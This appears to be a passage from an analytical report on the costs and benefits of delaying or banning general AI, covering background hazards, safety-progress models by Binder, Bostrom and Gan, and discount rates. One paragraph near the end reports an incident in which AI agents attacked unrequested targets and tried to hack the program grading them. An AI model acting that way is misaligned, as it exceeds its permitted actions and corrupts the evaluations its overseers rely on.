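The difference in the brackets is the background hazard, h. If the world faces a 0.3% chance of disaster each year with or without general AI, h is zero, and the delay does not reduce the chance of survival, however dangerous the world is. If general AI would cut the hazard from 0.3% to 0.2%, h is 0.1%.

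The table shows the loss from a 20-year delay. The last column gives the level that the launch risk would have to fall below for waiting to be worthwhile, assuming that launching now carries a 10% risk.

| Background hazard (h) | Survival lost over 20 years | Launch risk needed after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% a year | 1.0 percentage points | 9.1% |
| 0.1% a year | 2.0 points | 8.2% |
| 0.3% a year | 5.8 points | 4.4% |
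| 1% a year | 18.1 points | No launch is safe enough |

The table understates the requirement because it leaves out the benefits people miss while they wait. If only existing people count, the loss from ordinary deaths during the wait is more than seven times the loss from a background hazard of 0.1%.

Under a permanent rule, exposure to these other risks never ends. If the annual chance of disaster, h, stays at 0.1%, the cumulative chance is 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

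### How large the hazard is

Nature poses very little risk of human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species to put the yearly chance below one in 870,000. Natural pandemics can still be terrible, though humanity recovered from both the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, notes that the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans and the influenza killed tens of millions of people worldwide.

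For nuclear war, the largest survey of specialists comes from the Open Nuclear Network (2024). It questioned 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and the median participant spent nine hours on the answers. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people before 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

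Engineered pandemics divide forecasters even more. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated about a 1 in 30 chance that one causes an existential catastrophe within a century. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated such questions for months. The median expert on biological risk gave a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.01%.

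| Danger | Source | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | Open Nuclear Network, experts | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
| | Open Nuclear Network, superforecasters | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | Ord | 1 in 1,000 per century | 0.001% |
| Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | Ord | 1 in 30 per century | 0.03% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 2022 tournament, experts | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% |
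| | 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% by 2100 | 0.0001% |
| Extinction from any natural cause | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Below 0.0001% |

The nuclear estimates differ so much mainly because they describe different events. A war with ten million deaths would kill about 0.1% of humanity, while the break-even formula assigns zero value only to outcomes as final as extinction. If one such war in ten led to a permanent collapse, the experts' 0.25% would become 0.025% in the formula.

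Ord estimates the total existential risk over a century at 1 in 6, a figure quoted in the Australian Treasury lecture. He puts the risk from AI at about 1 in 10, and a delay doesn't increase exposure to that part. The remaining 7% or so comes to about 0.07% a year. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year in his 2007 review of climate policy, but he assumed that figure to set a discount rate.

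A background hazard of 0.1% is therefore near the top of the plausible range for final catastrophes, because it requires general AI to remove almost all of the danger from other sources. A hazard of 0.3% makes sense only for someone who counts every large nuclear war as the end of civilisation or is far more pessimistic than Ord.

Unknown dangers could make these figures too low. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. In the notes, Kenzi Amodei objects that astronomers can see about 10²² stars but no sign of any civilisation that has spread among them, so something must usually stop life from getting that far. A hostile superintelligence is an unlikely obstacle because it would itself probably spread through space, so humanity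 may still face some other danger. But the obstacle could equally lie in the past, for example in the origin of life, and the argument gives no yearly probability.

### Why faster technology can be safer

The main theoretical case against delay comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose model assumes that today's technology is already dangerous. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

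Faster progress could reduce the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous stage. Suppose the annual risk depends only on the level of technology, and at the current pace the world needs 50 years to develop the defences that would make it safe. At 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 5%. Doubling the pace halves the time and cuts the total risk to about 2.5%. Dangerous inventions also arrive sooner, so the annual risk may rise for a while even as the total falls.

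This works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed of development. A permanent standstill also makes catastrophe inevitable, because the present hazard never ends. In their December 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

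The other reason is that, as in Jones's model, richer societies will give up more income for safety. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall as the economy grows, like the Kuznets curve that economists have described for pollution. In the 2024 model, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion, γ, is above 1.

Their example sets γ at 1.5, growth at 2% and the current hazard at 0.1% a year. In this example, the hazard rises for about 25 more years before it falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year standstill would lower it by about 0.6. They chose some inputs to produce a clear curve, so the example illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate the risk.

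### When speed adds risk

Transition risk, the risk from developing a new technology, changes the result. If that risk is fixed for each technology, the total is the same at any speed, and only stopping before the dangerous ones would lower it. If developing several technologies at once makes each more dangerous, faster growth raises total transition risk. The growth rate that minimises risk may then be finite, but it stays positive as long as any state risk exists, according to the December 2025 paper as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

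2PM concludes that speed is "the only instrument that compresses exposure". The paper doesn't support that, because a positive rate of progress can still be slow. Suppose the yearly transition risk grows with the square of the speed of progress and is now nine times the yearly state risk. The safest speed is then a third of the current one. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from the arrival of general AI can accept the paper's mathematics and still favour slowing down.

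The result also applies to technology as a whole, whereas a narrow-only rule holds back one technology and lets others continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They add that their argument is not a case against regulating the use of risky technologies.

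But holding back general AI could slow economic growth and prolong the world's exposure to other catastrophic risks. In Sytsma's simulations, growth averages 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents. If the world became safe once output had doubled, that would take about 35 years with tools and 12 with agents. If other catastrophic risks totaled 0.1% a year until then, the cumulative risk would be 3.4% with tools and 1.2% with agents. The rule would then have to reduce the risk from general AI by at least 2.2 percentage points to offset the added risk from slower growth.

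That calculation assumes that wealth brings safety. Growth would probably bring better vaccines, but it might do little to prevent a war between rivals. Discussing a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner add that the Kuznets curve fails if countries don't coordinate, or if the values of a powerful AI become fixed before society has invested enough in safety.

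### What narrow AI does to the hazard

Under a narrow-only rule, the risk of other catastrophes during the delay depends partly on narrow AI. Specialised systems can help detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, and they might also give leaders better forecasts in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of whether forecasts could help reduce the risk of nuclear war. The study began by comparing the judgements of skilled forecasters with those of subject experts. A narrow AI system could contribute forecasts in the same way, provided that leaders trusted it.

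Narrow AI could also make weapons cheaper. Whether it helps attack or defence more depends on what companies and governments fund. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that they have strong incentives to develop dangerous capabilities, because these bring profit or military advantage. They have weaker incentives to invest in defence, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations.

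Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today and a safe general AI would lower it to 0.02%. If narrow defences cut the hazard to 0.06% during the delay, h is 0.04%, the difference between 0.06% and 0.02%, and a 20-year delay lowers the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points. If cheaper weapons instead double the hazard to 0.2%, h is 0.18%, and the same delay lowers the chance of survival by 3.5 points. Public spending on defensive biology could therefore make the delay under a narrow-only rule much less dangerous. The residual risk, q, already includes the misuse of specialised tools, so including that misuse in h would count it twice.

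Bostrom thinks that if global mortality changes dramatically around the time general AI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than fall, because medical benefits would arrive slowly, whereas weapons, political upheaval or war could kill people quickly. In his model, doubling ordinary mortality at that point shortens the best pause only modestly, though a greater rise would shorten it more.

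His judgement applies most directly to a pause that starts when general AI is nearly ready. A narrow-only rule that took effect earlier might keep the world further from that point, unless specialised systems continued to spread the same dangers.

### Whether general AI would make the world more dangerous

All of this assumes that general AI would lower the hazard, which Aschenbrenner himself has given reasons to doubt. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* names cheap, widespread access to new weapons of mass destruction as the main danger of superintelligence. He also warned that an international race to build it would create extreme risks.

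A war over who gets superintelligence first is mostly a transition risk. Delay would postpone such a war, but would prevent it only if rivals used the time to reach an agreement. The spread of new weapons is a state risk that would continue after general AI arrived. If that spread raised the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.3%, h would be negative, and a 20-year delay would improve the chance of survival by about 4 percentage points.

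Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a broader version of this argument, in which people solve the problem of controlling AI and then leave the other challenges to the AI. But two countries could each have an obedient superintelligence and still fight. General AI would lower the risk of war only if its owners used it for common defence, or if one side became so strong that nobody challenged it. The second outcome would risk a permanent dictatorship.

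Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Faster, Please! points out that early ones were more dangerous than today's because they had fewer safety procedures and controls. If general AI followed the same pattern, it would be dangerous when it arrived and become safer as people learned to manage it. A delay would then postpone the dangerous period without shortening it, unless people prepared in the meantime.

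No survey has estimated how general AI would change the risk of nuclear war or pandemics, so even the sign of h is uncertain. Someone who thinks general AI is equally likely to raise or lower the yearly hazard by 0.1 percentage points should set h at about zero. As with specialised tools, h should exclude any extra war risk from general AI that p already includes.

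## What waiting buys if safety research progresses

A temporary ban on general AI merely postpones the launch unless the launch becomes safer in the meantime. How long to wait depends on the background hazard, h, which accumulates with every year of delay, and the safety progress rate, s, which is the proportion by which the launch risk falls each year.

### Binder's stopping rule

Binder's 2021 model weighs these rates against each other. It counts only whether humanity reaches a safe future with superintelligence, and ignores whatever people gain or lose on the way. After t years, humanity has escaped other disasters with probability e^(−ht), and a launch risk that started at r₀ has fallen to r₀e^(−st). The chance that a launch at that point ends well is

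e^(−ht) × (1 − r₀e^(−st))

Suppose the risk has now fallen to r. One more year of waiting removes a fraction s of it, which adds about s × r to the chance of success. The same year exposes the world to a further hazard of h. That costs h × (1 − r), because another disaster changes the outcome only where the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

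r = h / (h + s)

The table starts from a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Background hazard (h) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 20% | None | 80% |
| 1% a year | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |

A yearly hazard of 2.5% is close to ordinary human mortality, since it is the death rate for people who have 40 years left on average. It suits someone who counts only people now alive. Someone who also counts future generations would use the risk to civilisation as a whole, for which 0.1% is near the top of the plausible range. These two people could agree completely about AI and still choose launch dates thirty years apart.

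However, the 2.5% rate is too high for a short wait. At the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year, the best wait is about ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

Waiting is worthwhile only if s is greater than h × (1 − r₀)/r₀. That threshold is four times the hazard when the starting risk is 20%, and nine times when it is 10%, as in the running example. In that example, safety work would have to cut the risk by about 7% a year to justify any delay for the sake of people now alive, but by only 0.9% a year if the hazard were 0.1%.

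Delay also postpones the benefits of general AI, and the model leaves this out. If each year of waiting reduces the value of the future by 0.5%, the effect is the same as adding 0.5 percentage points to h. The wait in the bottom row then falls from 30 years to about 13. Narrow AI reduces the loss from waiting by providing most of the benefits in the meantime.

Binder also notes that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it fears nuclear war, it might estimate its own risk of destruction at about 1% a year and accept a launch risk of up to about 9%, although the best threshold for humanity is about 1%. A safety technique that cut the launch risk from 15% to 8% could then increase the danger by prompting a launch that the higher risk had deterred.

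### Bostrom's timing tables

Bostrom measures the same trade-off in years of life. He assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5% before launch and, as in his go/no-go model, a 1,400-year lifespan after it. He then finds the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. The table shows some of his results.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
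| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, people die while waiting for very little reduction in risk. If it falls by 99% a year, a few months of work removes most of the danger. Long waits are best when the starting risk is high and progress takes years but is still fast enough for the reduction in risk to outweigh the ordinary deaths during the wait.

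In this model, an early launch can be risky. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about nine years, and launching then still carries a 32% risk. With a hazard of 0.1%, Binder's rule would extend the wait to 64 years and lower the risk to about 2%.

The results are also sensitive to the death rate. Lowering it from 2.5% to 0.75% lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about 11 years. Much of the case for haste therefore comes from the simplifying assumption that a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old are equally likely to die next year.

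Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady pace. Before general AI exists, researchers can only study its precursors. Once they have the finished system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

In his main illustration, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after general AI becomes available, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% a year for the next five years and at 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to 10.5% after 1.3 years, but only to 8.1% after another five. The best pause is 1.3 years, ending as progress slows. If people could also choose when the capability arrives, they would do best to speed up its arrival. If general AI would otherwise take five years to build,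 the best launch date for a 20% starting risk is 3.7 years earlier than the default, even including the pause.

This is the reasoning behind his advice to move quickly to general AI and pause briefly before deploying it. The advice depends on counting only people now alive. With the same rates of progress and a hazard of 0.1%, Binder's rule gives a pause of about 33 years. The advice also depends on the windfall, for which Bostrom chose the numbers himself.

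Medical advances from narrow AI would also change the answer. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without general AI, waiting 50 years would result in fewer deaths than waiting ten years would at present. A narrow-only rule that allowed such medicine could therefore be extended with fewer deaths.

### A pause when the benefit is income

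In *Extension for EAs*, a 2024 essay on Jones's model, Houlden asks the same question about growth instead of lifespan. Houlden assumes that general AI brings 30% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction for as long as it runs. During a six-month pause, the economy grows 2% a year, and safety work lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%.

The pause raises welfare only if risk aversion, γ, is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In those cases it can raise the value of the future by up to 3.27%, and in the others it causes losses of around 0.4%. Jones's simple rule suggests why γ matters. If γ is 2, society should run this AI for about five years at a total risk of about 5%, so cutting the annual risk by a tenth lowers the total by only half a percentage point. With log utility (γ = 1), society should run it for 80 years at a total risk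 of 55%, and the same cut lowers the total by nearly four points.

Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, no pause was best in most cases, but a five-year pause was best in one, bringing the yearly risk down to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause was best in another, bringing it down to 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden posted a correction because the code had settled on local optima, meaning pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not always the best overall. Correcting the code revealed further cases in which some pause is best, so the original table probably understated the case for pausing.

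Houlden warns that waiting does not make AI safer by itself and that a pause needs to come with investment in safety research. This is a practical problem for a narrow-only rule, because companies fund much of this research from their general AI business.

### Whether safety research needs the systems a ban forbids

If researchers learn most from the most capable systems, a ban could slow the progress it is waiting for. By Bostrom's numbers, a ten-year ban imposed before general AI exists would reduce a 20% risk to 12%, with the risk falling by 5% a year. A 1.3-year pause with the finished system would reduce it to 10.5%, and about an eighth as many people would die during the pause as during the ban. Doing both would bring the risk to about 6%, but each year of the ban would reduce it much less than a year of the pause.

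The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, also favours slowing down late, because the danger is greater then and more capable AI can help with the safety work. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei regards the 2023 call for a pause as premature because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. Amodei wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

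If models became worth studying only recently, as he argues, researchers would have learned little under a 2023 ban, but a freeze now would leave them with useful models to study. Working on smaller and existing models is therefore one way around the difficulty, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would leave safety researchers enough of both to keep experimenting. A strict narrow-only rule would take these models away from everyone, including safety researchers. Even under a freeze, what researchers learned might not apply to much stronger systems.

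Another reply is to exempt contained research. A few supervised laboratories could build and study general systems nobody may deploy, which would preserve most of Bostrom's windfall. But containment can fail. Ball reports that Amodei changed his mind partly because of an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. An exemption would also let the most dangerous step, building the system, go ahead under the ban. It would make sense only if deployment carried much more of the risk than development.

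Researchers could do theoretical work, such as studying the mathematics of AI goals or designs that are easier to inspect, without building a dangerous system. This kind of fundamental work makes up the slowest stage in Bostrom's illustration, which cuts the risk by 2% a year, so a 20% risk takes 34 years to halve. That pace still justifies a wait of about 70 years against a hazard of 0.1%, but no wait against ordinary mortality, for which progress would have to exceed 3% a year. General models could speed up theoretical work, as they already have in mathematics, but a strict rule would remove that help too.

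### Gan's ceiling and deadline

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors. A cap alone could delay AI indefinitely, so Gan adds a deadline, under which no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and asks when a regulator can promise both.

His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. Without any safety work, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the cap takes at least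 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months available, made up of 18 months of development and 12 months of permitted delay.

One policy that can keep both promises is for the laboratory to stop improving its AI for a year and spend all its computing power on safety. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The policy works as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's baseline.

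At that minimum productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the baseline. Customers get no service until month 30, so they lose all the value of AI services over the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13%, because the services become far more valuable later on. If safety research is as productive as in the baseline, a policy with 7.5 months of learning also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

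Most of these numbers rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year of acceptable delay and the figure of three companies. It also guessed that its cap would reduce the 75% to about 40%, and Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from that guess. The group wrote that it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers as examples. Gan describes his results as implications of those judgements, not as estimates. He also assumes that the laboratory obeys, that assessors can measure the danger, and that the danger ends when the 18 months of development are complete.

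The speed of safety progress matters most. A halving every 2.9 months is a fall of about 94% a year, compared with the 10% used in the examples of Binder's rule. If safety research is only half as productive as the baseline, no policy can keep both promises. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project itself, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

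More effort can speed up safety research, within limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed. In Gan's scenario, though, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

Gan's model also estimates how much it matters if early safety research becomes obsolete. He considers a one-year pause in which the computing power normally used for development goes to safety. He assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, but that half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end. The best time for the pause is then nine months into the scenario, when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points. A pause at the start lowers it by nearly as much,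 45 points. But the scenario starts with AI that can already do all of a software engineer's work, so the result doesn't extend to a ban that stops well short of general AI.

Under Gan's policy, the laboratory runs general models throughout, even while customers wait, and releases much stronger ones at the end, so this isn't a narrow-only rule either. Its low risk is evidence for pausing while still using general AI. A narrow-only rule would achieve a similar result only if safety work went nearly as well without those models.

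### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire by causing a sudden jump in AI when it ends, because chips keep improving while developers wait. Researchers call the unused capacity an overhang. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. A ban on general AI would probably slow that growth by reducing demand for chips, but would not stop it.

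A jump is not always harmful. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during it, because the laboratory later spends less time operating each of the more dangerous systems. After about month 13, such a pause raises the risk, because the laboratory spends it running a system that is already dangerous.

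Gan's model assumes that an advance is equally dangerous however fast it comes, and the benefit of an early pause depends on that assumption. If rushing made each step more dangerous, catching up quickly after a pause could add risk. Under Binder's rule, ten years of progress at 10% a year cuts a launch risk of 20% to 7.4%. This overhang effect would have to multiply the launch risk by 2.7 to cancel that gain, but a smaller effect would still cancel part of it.

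Regulators could limit the problem by capping the computing power developers may use once a ban ends. Gan's laboratory does this when it uses an eighth of its capacity to follow its original path. A ban that simply expired would set no such cap.

### Evidence that it is time to lift the ban

Binder's rule implies that a ban should end when the loss from another year of delay exceeds the risk that year removes. This can happen because the risk has become small or because progress has stalled. Suppose the launch risk is 8% and falls by 2% of its value each year, so that another year removes 0.16 percentage points. At an annual hazard of 0.1%, the loss from waiting is about 0.09 points, and the ban should continue. If ordinary deaths count in full, the loss is about 0.7 points, and the ban should end.

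Launching general AI is not always justified when safety research stalls. If progress stopped with the risk at 8%, the choice would again be between launching and a permanent narrow-only rule. In the running example, launching at that risk would be justified if narrow AI delivers half of the gain, but not if it delivers nine-tenths.

Regulators would therefore need to know both the level of the risk and how fast it is falling. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The most informative evidence would probably be a record of safety methods developed on one generation of AI that kept working on the next without redesign. Tests of the finished system would also help, although Bostrom expects them to be better at exposing terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

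To judge the evidence, the AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as a company's employees and average their estimates. It warns that companies would press the assessors to find little danger. It admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk by ordinary standards, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a US government project to build general AI, recommends continuously assessing whether the project is on track to control systems smarter than people, and keeping the option to turn back. Such reviews could also inform a decision to end a ban.

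A ban can end on a set date, which leaves the danger uncertain, or when a condition is met, which leaves its length uncertain. Gan finds that if a cap on risk sets the pace, the delay is 12 months at his baseline productivity for safety research, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter of it. Under rules that fix how laboratories divide their computing power, the dates are fixed but the danger varies. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer operating dangerous systems. The US bill's pause would leave the danger just as uncertain, since its end does not depend on safety.

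Conditions for lifting a ban can also become excuses for endless delay. Bostrom doubts that anyone could write criteria precise enough to apply, and he describes how a ban could outlast its purpose without anyone intending it. Decision-makers are usually neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. A ban that expired unless legislators renewed it on fresh evidence of progress would make endless delay harder, but it could lapse just as safety research was starting to produce results.

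## How the discount rate changes the verdict

The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year it is delayed, and every calculation about waiting depends on it. A high rate can favour either a ban on general AI or a quick launch, depending on which benefits or harms arrive late.

### Impatience and the expectation of being richer

Economists have two separate reasons for discounting, and the Ramsey rule, from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds them together:

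r = ρ + γg

Here r is the discount rate for money, not the launch risk. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which wellbeing loses weight merely because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and γ is risk aversion. The second term is included because an extra dollar adds less to a richer person's welfare.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and g is 2%, which makes r 5%. In 20 years people will consume about 1.5 times as much as now, so an extra $100 then will add as much welfare as $45 today. Impatience lowers that to $37. If general AI raised growth to 10%, people would consume seven times as much after 20 years, and the extra $100 would be worth $1.50 today.

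The growth term, γg, applies only to money. Jones's model already converts income into welfare, so its discount rate should be ρ alone. Adding γg would count the falling value of extra income twice.

### The rates governments use

The UK Treasury's manual for judging public projects, the Green Book, long used a discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for impatience, 2% for growth (with γ at 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. Using that rate to assess an AI ban would count some of the extinction risk twice, in the discount rate and again in p, q or h.

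Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended lowering expected growth to 1.5%, raising γ to 1.25 and subtracting 0.5 percentage points because the chance of a rare economic disaster makes saving more valuable. This gives 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when society is already doing well. According to the University of York (2026), the government has now lowered its headline rate to 3%.

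US rates have changed more abruptly. Circular A-4 is the guidance federal agencies use to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Its 2003 version used 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment. The 2023 version replaced both with 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for distant effects, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew the 2023 version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) similarly replaced the 2023 guidance on federal programmes with the 1992 version.

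| Guidance | Near-term rate | Long-term rate |
|---|---|---|
| US Circular A-4, 2023 (withdrawn) | 2% | Falls to 1.1% |
| US Circular A-4, 2003 (in force) | 3% and 7% | No automatic decline |
| UK Green Book before the 2026 change | 3.5% | 3% from year 31, 2.5% from year 76 |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 3% | 2.5% from year 31, 2.25% from year 76 |

A $1 trillion benefit 50 years from now is worth $372 billion today at a 2% discount rate, $228 billion at 3% and $34 billion at 7%. The choice of rate can therefore change the estimated value of general AI's late benefits elevenfold.

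Freeman and Groom would allow a discount rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, that pay off most when society is in trouble. A rule that prevented an AI disaster resembles these projects in some ways, whereas general AI's extra income would arrive in the richest futures and would call for a higher rate. But because transformational projects may change the growth rate itself, Freeman and Groom recommend a full welfare analysis in both cases instead of a standard rate.

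### What a ten-year delay costs

Suppose general AI would bring $1 trillion of extra income every year, forever. The table shows what that income is worth today if it starts now and if it starts in ten years.

| Discount rate | Starts now | Starts in 10 years | Cost of the delay | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 trillion | $90.5 trillion | $9.5 trillion | 9% |
| 3% | $33.3 trillion | $24.8 trillion | $8.5 trillion | 26% |
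| 8% | $12.5 trillion | $5.8 trillion | $6.7 trillion | 54% |

A higher rate lowers the delay's cost in dollars but increases the share of the total that is lost. The dollar figure matters when comparing the delay with something people value today, such as avoiding immediate deaths. The share matters when deciding whether a safer launch later is better than a riskier one now. Someone who cared only about this income, and thought a launch now had a 90% chance of success, would accept the delay at a 1% rate only if it raised that chance to more than 99%. At 3%, they would reject the delay even if it made success certain. Extinction would also destroy everything people already have, so the full comparison is more favourable to waiting.

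The cost also depends on whether the economy catches up after the delay. If the extra income grew by 2% a year and the discount rate were 3%, delaying the whole stream by ten years would cost $25.6 trillion. If income instead jumped after the delay to the level it would have reached anyway, the cost would be $9.3 trillion.

Sytsma's valuations use a discount rate of 8%, which is higher than every official rate in the table. But it is close to the rate of about 7.8% that the Ramsey rule gives for Agent World's average growth, using Freeman and Groom's values for ρ and γ. For Tool World's growth the rule gives 3%, so no single rate suits both worlds.

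### Jones's results with less discounting

Jones found that a lower discount rate, which gives more weight to future generations, is a clear reason for caution only if AI does not lengthen lives. He lowered the yearly discount on future welfare, after allowing for births, from 1% in his baseline to −0.45%, so that births add future people faster than impatience reduces their weight. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for an AI that immediately brings infinite consumption, a scenario he calls a singularity.

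| Risk aversion (γ) | Income only, baseline | Income only, less discounting | Mortality halved, baseline | Mortality halved, less discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

When γ is 2 and AI brings only income, infinite consumption raises total welfare from 325 to 350 in the baseline, and from 1,233 to 1,273 with a lower discount rate. The gain rises from 25 to about 40, but the value of the future that people put at risk grows almost fourfold. The gain grows more slowly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway, and a patient planner gives more weight to those later, richer years.

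Halving mortality has the opposite effect because mortality is a kind of discounting. In the baseline, discounting and deaths together reduce the weight on the future by 2% a year. Halving mortality lowers this to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. With less discounting, the rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. Total welfare then rises to 14,000, more than eleven times what it would be without AI, and a planner would risk almost everything to get it.

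The 91% depends heavily on how close the remaining rate is to zero. If births and impatience exactly cancelled out, the cut-off would be 52%. Jones also holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and much of the 14,000 is the welfare of additional people. He replies with a simpler example in which the number of births stays constant and lifespans double, which doubles the population. A utilitarian would then accept a 50% risk, but this example still counts a larger population as a gain. If births fell enough to keep the population growing at its old rate, the cut-off would return to 3.1%.

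Low discounting also makes medical advances from narrow AI far more important. If specialised AI could halve mortality by itself while growth stayed at 2%, general AI would add only infinite consumption. The break-even risk would then be 6.1% in the baseline and 0.35% with less discounting. A patient planner would therefore accept almost no risk if narrow systems could also lengthen lives, but an enormous risk if only general AI could.

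### Longer lives and better lives

Bostrom considers impatience among people now alive. He leaves out the usual reason for discounting, that people might die before enjoying a later benefit, because his model counts deaths separately. At a 3% rate, a lifespan of 1,400 years counts as about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people can now expect count as 18. The highest risk worth taking in his go/no-go model therefore falls from 97% to 44%. It is 61% at a 1.5% rate and 32% at 5%.

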